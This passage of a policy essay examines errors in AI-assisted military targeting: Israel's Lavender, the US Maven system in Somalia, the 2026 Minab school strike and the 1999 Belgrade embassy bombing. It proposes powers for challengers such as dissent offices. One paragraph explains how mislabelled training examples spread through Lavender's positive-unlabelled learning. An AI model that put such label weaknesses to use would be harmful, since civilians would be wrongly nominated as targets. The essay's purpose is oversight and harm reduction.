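| A lowered threshold | Shared | One decision adds a whole band of weaker matches | Abraham |
| A broader definition of a Hamas operative | Shared | Police officers and civil defence workers enter as groups | The Guardian |
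| Stale records | Shared | Many nominations draw on the same neglected database | Kingsley |
| Difficult terrain or weather | Shared | The same model misreads many similar images | Airwars |
| A phone passed to a relative | One-off | One family's decision misleads the software about one person | Abraham |
| A namesake | One-off | Two particular men happen to share a name and nickname | Abraham |

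Lavender's reported design would make label errors spread easily. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a presentation by Unit 8200's head of AI and data science about a tool "for finding new terrorists", which it believes was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The tool used positive-unlabelled learning, in which engineers give an algorithm examples of known militants and a much larger set of people whose status is unconfirmed, and the algorithm looks for people in the larger set who resemble the examples. If the engineers mistakenly include a firefighter among the known militants, the data may contain no firefighters confirmed as civilians to offset the error.

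The one-off causes are harder to sort than they appear in the table. Imagine a Hamas member who buys a new phone and gives the old one to his brother, a baker. The database still links the old phone to the militant. The software may follow it to the baker's home, or the model may give the baker a high score because a militant used the phone. Correcting that record would protect only the baker's household, so the mistake looks like a one-off.

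But the system that generated the nomination also relied on a general rule that a phone identifies its recorded owner. Human Rights Watch considers a phone an unreliable proxy for a person, especially in a war. If the army required a recent voice match before anyone relied on a phone link, that change would protect the baker and many others in the same position. Whether the error is one-off or shared therefore depends on whether we attribute it to the gift of the phone or to the rule.

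The value of s could depend on whether errors caused by phones changing hands count as shared or one-off. The officer B. told Abraham that phones passed to a son, an older brother or "just a random man" caused most of Lavender's mistakes. If they caused 60%, and the remaining errors were half shared and half one-off, s would be 0.2 with the phone errors counted as one-off and 0.8 with them counted as shared. With p = 0.5, a system-level challenge would remove 370 names at the lower value of s and 1,480 at the higher.

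An error can be treated as shared if one feasible change to the generating system would remove it along with others like it. By that standard, most phone errors look shared. Many namesake errors might be too, if the army could require a second identifier such as a date of birth. Adding the voice match to the system, however, would mean more single-target review, because someone has to check each name. At ten minutes a name, 37,000 names would take about three person-years, unless software did most of the comparisons.

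B.'s "most" also calls for some caution, because officers eventually checked only whether a target sounded male. That check would catch cases where a militant's wife had his phone, but it would miss a male civil defence worker who was wrongly nominated and answered his own phone. Phone errors may have seemed common partly because they were among the few mistakes officers could notice.

### What outsiders can see

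Outsiders see only strikes, but s also covers nominations that never led to one. They also often cannot tell which strikes involved AI. Human Rights Watch, for example, could not document when or where Israel used its digital tools.

Even an official admission of a civilian death may reveal little about how the target was chosen. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, died in Iraq on the night of the Maven-assisted American strikes of February 2024, and the military later accepted that it had killed a civilian. A spokesperson told Airwars and *The Independent* first that there was "no indication" that anyone had used AI in the targeting, and then that the military could not tell. Airwars has also reviewed hundreds of American civilian-harm assessments and says that none includes an investigation of the technology behind the choice of target, so a researcher who obtained all those files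 still could not calculate s.

Civilian deaths are a poor measure of wrong nominations. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* lists several ways in which an attack can kill civilians. The attacker may misidentify the target or fail to notice people nearby, a weapon may have unexpected effects, or a commander may knowingly accept some deaths in order to hit a real military objective. Only misidentification is clearly a wrong nomination. A wrong nomination can also cause no deaths, for example when an army strikes the empty house of a man it has wrongly listed.

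Israel's own records may not help much in telling shared errors from one-off errors. Eleven officers involved in choosing targets told Kingsley's team that after-action reviews rarely tried to count the civilians killed. Without such a count, the army could not test its estimates of civilian harm, and it would have had little reason to investigate what caused each error.

The best evidence that errors share causes comes from reading many cases together. In *The Civilian Casualty Files*, Khan (2021) analysed American casualty assessments in aggregate to look for patterns, which military officials admitted they had not done. According to The New York Times, which published the investigation, similar failures of intelligence and surveillance recurred, and the documents repeatedly pointed to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information so that it fits an existing belief. This makes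 s unlikely to be near zero for those campaigns, but it isn't enough to estimate s. Confirmation bias is also much harder to fix than a bad label, so p could be low even if s is high.

### Somalia before and after Maven

The nearest thing to a public before-and-after study covers Somalia. Airwars and The Intercept published it together in November 2026, as Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026) and *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). In December 2017, Maven's image-recognition software reached Baledogle airbase, where American special forces were stationed. The study compares alleged American strikes in the two years before it arrived with those in the two years after. In the table below, the first two rows and the last row come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the Intercept article, and the third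 row is calculated by division.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 people. The higher rate accounts for the other 19 deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but the difference could easily be chance because the counts are small, at roughly nine strikes in the earlier period and a little over 30 in the later one.

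The rules changed at about the same time. According to Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019), President Donald Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" in March 2017, which reportedly weakened protections for civilians. Strikes had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Lower-level commanders could now approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

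The number of strikes began to climb before the software arrived. Amnesty counted at least 35 in 2017 and 47 in 2018, according to the Mail & Guardian. A retired general told Amnesty that the rules had become so loose that virtually all military-age men in areas held by al-Shabaab, the main insurgent group, were considered legitimate targets. If that is true, people had introduced a large shared error without using a model.

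The Intercept acknowledges these other factors and says that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role from a large enough set of cases. It concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, which is a fair reply to advocates who say it did. But the figures cannot rule out that harm would have risen further without Maven. They also cannot be used to estimate s, because they do not separate wrong nominations from other causes of death.

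Even the number of deaths is in dispute. In early 2020, US Africa Command maintained that its operations in Somalia had killed or injured only two civilians in more than a decade (The Intercept, 2020). An older Airwars page, *US Forces in Somalia*, estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007 from declared or likely American actions. The new study's minimum for four years alone is 104 deaths, presumably because it includes strikes that are harder to attribute to the United States. American forces have carried out at least 104 strikes in Somalia this year (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*), but a similar study of the current campaign would have less official material to work with because the command stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian-harm assessments in 2025.

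Shabibi also describes a case in which Maven's role is known. During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed near the Syrian village of Barisha. The ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were farm labourers driving home. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm, though the US military rejected his claim of harm.

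If Barakat is right, the software correctly found a vehicle and people wrongly took it for a threat. That could be a one-off misjudgement during a dangerous raid, or a shared error if crews tend to treat any vehicle Maven flags near a raid as hostile. Investigators would need to compare many such alerts to find out which.

### Data that would settle the question

To estimate s, an army would need a blind accuracy test on a random sample of all its nominations, including the ones it never struck. A second group of reviewers would then record the cause of each error and judge whether one change to the generating system would remove it along with others. Some names would have to remain undecided for lack of evidence, and the army should report how many.

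Unit 8200 may already have most of what it needs to estimate s roughly. If its original sample contained 400 names, about 40 were wrong. Sorting those 40 by cause would give s to within about 15 percentage points, which could be enough because the break-even value in the example was only 0.1. Narrowing the margin to five points would take about 370 wrong names, which would require a sample of about 3,700.

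The army could check the sorting by making the proposed fixes on a copy of the system and counting how many wrong names disappeared and how many valid targets were lost. To estimate p, someone outside the dissent office could plant a few hundred false labels in another copy and see whether the office found them. That would test only whether the office can find a fault, not whether the service would fix it.

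Researchers may be able to recover c from records of the war in Gaza. According to Kingsley, some Israeli units confirmed a man as a militant only if they overheard him talking about his role in Hamas's military wing, while three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The army denies that this was its policy and says that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. If the logs survive, researchers could compare how many names each kind of unit rejected and how often later evidence supported those rejections.

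For Maven, the Pentagon would have to record the software's role in each strike, the model version and the rules in force. Researchers could then compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules in the same months. They would need about 600 strikes in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 14% to 20% in the share of strikes that harm civilians, while the Somalia study had 217 strikes altogether.

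## Does anyone have to act on a challenge?

In the error model, p was the chance that a dissent office finds a shared cause and gets it fixed. It equals the chance of finding the cause multiplied by the chance that someone acts on the finding. If an office finds four in five shared causes but only one in ten of its findings is acted on, p is 0.08, and finding every cause would raise it only to 0.1. The American strike on a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab, on the first day of the 2026 Iran war, shows how a finding can fail to lead to a fix.

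On the morning of 28 February, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school during lessons. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the local prosecutor's final count as 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. Iranian state media reported a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults. The planners meant to hit a Revolutionary Guard naval base next door, but they used coordinates from a Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) database that still listed the school as part of the base.

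### Seven years of objections

Satellite images had shown the change long before the strike. In 2013 the school and the base shared a compound, but by 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance. A 2018 image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation.

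According to press reports cited by 25 senators, an analyst thought in 2019 that the site had changed from a naval facility into a school. But the analyst entered this remark in a digital tool that had no connection to the authoritative database from which planners develop targets. The fullest description is in the letter that the senators sent to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth and Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command on 13 July 2026, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026).

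The remark challenged a single target. The analyst may have meant it only as a routine note, because nobody was about to bomb Minab in 2019. But it was correct, and it came more than six years before the strike.

According to the senators, the site came up for review several more times, but nobody updated the database. The reviewers may have missed the school, or seen it and recorded it elsewhere, so these reviews are better described as lost opportunities than as objections. An image from December 2025 showed people apparently playing in the school's yard.

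The next objections concerned far more than one school. On 7 July 2026 CNN, citing three anonymous sources, reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings about out-of-date intelligence on Iranian targets. According to the most detailed summary, from China's state news agency Xinhua (2026), the target databases MIDB and MARS both carried clear notices that users had to update information on Iranian targets before using it. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes alerts built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

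Other summaries of the same CNN report suggest that people also gave warnings. Common Dreams writes that senior officials received messages saying the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted", and the Turkish agency Anadolu Ajansı (2026) describes messages between intelligence and military officials. These messages could be the software's alerts, or analysts may have sent separate warnings.

The warnings amounted to a system-level challenge because they applied to a whole class of records. A commander who accepted them would have had to recheck many sites. Where software issued them, they were also automated challenges, though the software was much simpler than the challengers described earlier. It warned that the information was old without looking for evidence that a particular record was wrong.

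| Date | Objection | Kind of challenge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | An analyst notes that the site appears to be a school | Single-target | The note never reaches the targeting database |
| Before the strike | Officials reportedly receive messages that old targets need re-vetting | System-level | Commanders approve the targets anyway |
| Before the strike | Databases warn users to update information on Iran | System-level and automated | Commanders bypass the warnings |

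All three kinds of challenge seem to have been made, and all three failed, though the two later rows may describe the same warnings. The analyst who knew about the school did not reach anyone who was choosing targets, and the warnings that did reach the right people did not mention a school. If those warnings had led someone to recheck the site, the December image would probably have been enough to take the site off the target list, even without the analyst's note.

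Two of CNN's sources said commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency". According to Xinhua's summary, Pentagon leaders pressed their subordinates for targets in the last stage before the war and for weeks afterwards. Analysts therefore updated information on missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile threats first. Information on lower-priority sites was not updated and was in some cases ten years old.

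That order of work was sensible, but it does not explain why planners kept unchecked fixed sites on the list for the first day. The senators point out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war.

### The unpublished investigation

One of CNN's sources said that officials knew within days what had gone wrong, and added, "It was obviously old info." Cohen writes in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a second CNN report from July 2026, that within a week analysts had finished the first two stages of a battle damage assessment, which check whether a strike hit and damaged its intended target. The results indicated that the United States was responsible.

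In a third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant images and other intelligence to explain what happened. Cohen's sources said this almost always follows a noteworthy strike, but by early July nobody had ordered it. They also said Central Command had "locked down" the interviews with people involved in the strike, so only a handful of officers could read them. A US official replied that the incident needed an independent investigation, which replaced the third stage and could not run at the same time as it.

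The official had a reasonable case for excluding agencies that might share the blame from deciding who was at fault. But American forces were still striking Iran, and their planners could have used the interviews to look for similar mistakes. If the database still listed one school as part of a naval base, it might have mislabeled other schools and clinics too.

The investigating officer submitted a report in April, but Central Command kept it. The official told CNN that the failures went back years and needed more examination. The 25 senators asked for the complete report, a public version and a plan to prevent a recurrence, all by 20 July. In mid-October, Crust News, citing Bloomberg, reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the investigating officer's report would stay unpublished until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon had apparently not released it by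 early December.

In September a UN fact-finding mission reached harsher conclusions than the Pentagon has made public. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime in Minab. Crust News quotes the mission as concluding that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible. Neither the State Department nor the Pentagon was obliged to answer the findings one by one.

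### AI's part in the strike

Early accounts mostly blamed the database. In March the Washington Post (2026), which had also asked about AI, reported that the strike probably resulted from an intelligence error on the target list. On this view, people created the record, failed to correct it and then relied on it. Others linked the strike to automation. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reported a Ukrainian drone developer's opinion that the strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

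Bloomberg's September investigation, as Erfan summarises it, combines the two explanations. Officials involved in the internal review cited flawed intelligence, old images, staff cuts and an overreliance on AI. The Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and none of them reviewed the Minab site. Maven had also cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the school.

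Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. The company and the investigators could both be right. If staff skip a check because they wrongly believe the software does it, nobody does the check, even though the software works as designed. Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blames AI goes further than the investigators' findings.

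Minab tests whether a correct objection leads to action, and it hardly matters for that test who or what proposed the target. It reveals little about how often a model nominates the wrong target, because people made this record many years ago and the same strike could have happened with a paper list. It also doesn't test whether a dissent office can find a fault in a model, since anyone with a recent satellite image could have spotted the playground.

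It was also an easy case for a challenger, because the evidence was visible, the site did not move and the correction was simple. An objection to Lavender's training labels would be much harder to explain to a commander in a hurry, so I expect it would fare worse under the same rules. A system that generates targets from the same database would have no more evidence than the planners had that the school was not part of a base.

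### The embassy in Belgrade

The United States had already bombed the wrong building because of old records. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. George Tenet, then CIA director, explained the mistake to the House intelligence committee that July.

The CIA had meant to nominate the headquarters of the Yugoslav arms procurement agency. An officer had the street address but needed the building's exact position, so they estimated it from known addresses on parallel streets. This method, borrowed from land navigation, gives only an approximate position. The estimate pointed to the embassy, about 300 metres from the real headquarters.

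Several reviews should have caught this. But the embassy had moved to that site in 1996, and the databases still gave its old address in another part of the city. Reviewers who checked the databases for sensitive buildings near the target found none. Tenet told the committee that nobody who knew what the building was had been consulted at any stage.

One intelligence officer had doubts before the strike. According to the official American accounts, the officer thought the procurement agency was probably somewhere else nearby, but did not know that the building was an embassy. The officer raised this informally with colleagues and with military staff working on targets in Europe, but the target stayed on the list.

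This officer came closer to stopping a strike than the analyst in 2019, who was not dealing with one. Both had useful knowledge but no procedure for turning it into a decision. The officer's doubts might also have failed a strict test of evidence, because the officer could not have proved that the building was an embassy. It should have been enough to show that the reasons for calling it a headquarters were weak.

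The Belgrade case also suggests that speed alone doesn't explain why warnings fail. NATO struck about 900 targets in 78 days, or roughly 12 a day, far below the American pace in Iran. Tenet said the procurement headquarters was the only target the CIA nominated in the whole campaign, yet the warning about it didn't stop the strike.

### Four powers

The two cases suggest that any challenger, whether an analyst, a dissent office or software, would need the same four powers. Software would need a person to use some of them on its behalf.

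An analyst who thinks a base has become a school needs to be able to mark the site as disputed in the authoritative database that supplies its coordinates. Anyone who opened the file would then see the objection, the date of the image behind it and the name of someone to call. The analyst would not need the power to delete targets, which a careless or malicious user might use to remove a real one.

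The changes made after Minab do not fully provide such a route. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises another Bloomberg report, says Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military has also added more public information and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets.

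This brings Maven much closer to being an automated challenger, and a check of this kind might have detected the playground. However, Maven cannot correct the authoritative databases by itself. That limit is sensible, since software that rewrote them could spread its errors to every other user, but it means a person has to transfer each finding to the databases. If nobody does, a planner who uses the database without Maven will see the old entry, as planners did after the analyst's note in 2019.

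Objections would be harder to lose if a named officer had to accept or reject each one in writing by a deadline and give a reason. If an analyst objected that a building was a school, the officer might reply that "the latest image, from December, still shows naval vehicles," which someone else could check. A reply of "expediency" would not address whether the building is a school.

Aman's 2008 procedure shows that the duty to reply is weak without a penalty, because the Research Division ignored the opposite case on Egypt. The easiest penalty is to keep the target off the list until someone answers. At present, a planner who ignores a warning can still use the coordinates. A hold would give the people who want to attack the target a reason to reply.

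The power to suspend a class of targets matters most when a challenger knows that many records are unreliable but not which ones are wrong. Before the Iran war, that class might have been every fixed site that nobody had compared with an image from the past year. A dissent office with this power could have removed them all from the first day's list without knowing anything about Minab.

Whether commanders could tolerate this depends on how quickly the sites could return to the list. Suppose 300 of the first 1,000 targets fell into the class. Comparing each with a recent image for ten minutes would take 50 hours, or about one long day for six analysts. If a tenth of the sites raised doubts, and each needed eight more hours of work, 30 analysts could finish in another day, or six in a working week. The other 270 could go back on the list after the first check.

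A ten-minute check would miss some mistakes. An image would show a playground but might not show a clinic on the second floor of an office block. In Belgrade, an analyst might have seen only a large modern building. The suspension would have to last longer when the address was uncertain.

Finally, a challenger needs protection. In 2025 the DIA assessed the damage from American strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities without waiting for Central Command to ask. According to Cohen, its finding that the strikes had not "obliterated" Iran's capabilities angered Hegseth and the White House, and the agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his post. One of Cohen's sources said that Pentagon leaders wanted to avoid a repeat of that episode after Minab, which might explain why nobody ordered the third-stage review.

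Anonymous officials gave that explanation, and the official reason for skipping the review was different. But an analyst who had watched the director lose his job could decide to keep quiet without knowing which explanation was true. The Belgrade officer seems to have fared better. In 2000 the CIA dismissed one employee and disciplined six others over the bombing, and Tenet reportedly praised the officer who had raised doubts.

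Praise a year later does little for someone who is deciding whether to interrupt a strike tonight. A service could let challengers take unanswered objections to an inspector general, and bar commanders from deciding the promotions of people who contest their targets. The Control Department has relied more on the trust of the head of Aman, which works only as long as the head wants to hear objections.

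The four powers differ in importance. In Minab, either a route into the database or a suspension of old records would probably have saved the school. In Belgrade, the officer reached people who worked on the targets, so a duty to answer the challenge, with the target on hold until someone did, would have helped more. Protection alone would not have stopped either strike, but without it people may not use the other three powers.

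### Commanders and the veto

Commanders have a serious objection to giving anyone outside the chain of command a veto. A commander answers for the whole campaign, including the soldiers and civilians who die because an attack came too late, whereas a dissent office would answer only for the mistakes it let through. If people blamed the office for every school the military hit but never for a missile battery that survived, it would have a strong incentive to block too many attacks.

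A veto could also make it less clear who is responsible for the attacks that go ahead. If a dissent office could block any target, a commander might treat its silence as approval and take the duty to verify less seriously, and after a mistake the commander and the office could each blame the other.

The reply is that a challenger can have all four powers without a veto. The office would suspend a target or a class of targets, and the commander could lift the suspension by signing a statement naming the site, giving the date of the latest evidence and explaining why the attack could not wait. Launchers preparing to fire would be exempt. The commander would remain responsible for the decision but could not bypass a warning without leaving a record.

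Armed forces already accept stronger limits on a commander's authority than this. A crew can abandon an attack that a commander has approved, and nobody regards the crew as a rival commander.

But a commander under enough pressure might sign for all 300 sites at once. Requiring a separate signature for each site would slow this down, and large batches could also require a more senior officer's approval. In the Iran war, though, the pressure for targets reportedly came from the top of the Pentagon, so sending the decision upwards might only have sped up approval. The statements would still help investigators afterwards if someone outside the chain of command could read them, though what happened to the Minab report gives little reason to expect that.

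For old records of fixed sites, it may therefore be better to agree on a firm rule before a war starts. The targeting software could block the release of a building's coordinates unless someone had compared the record with an image from, say, the past 90 days. Commanders would help to choose the number of days and the exceptions while there was no urgent demand for targets. The databases already carried a warning to update information on Iran before using it, so the rule would only make an existing instruction impossible to skip. On 28 February, it would have held back the entry for the naval base in Minab until an analyst had looked at an image of the school.
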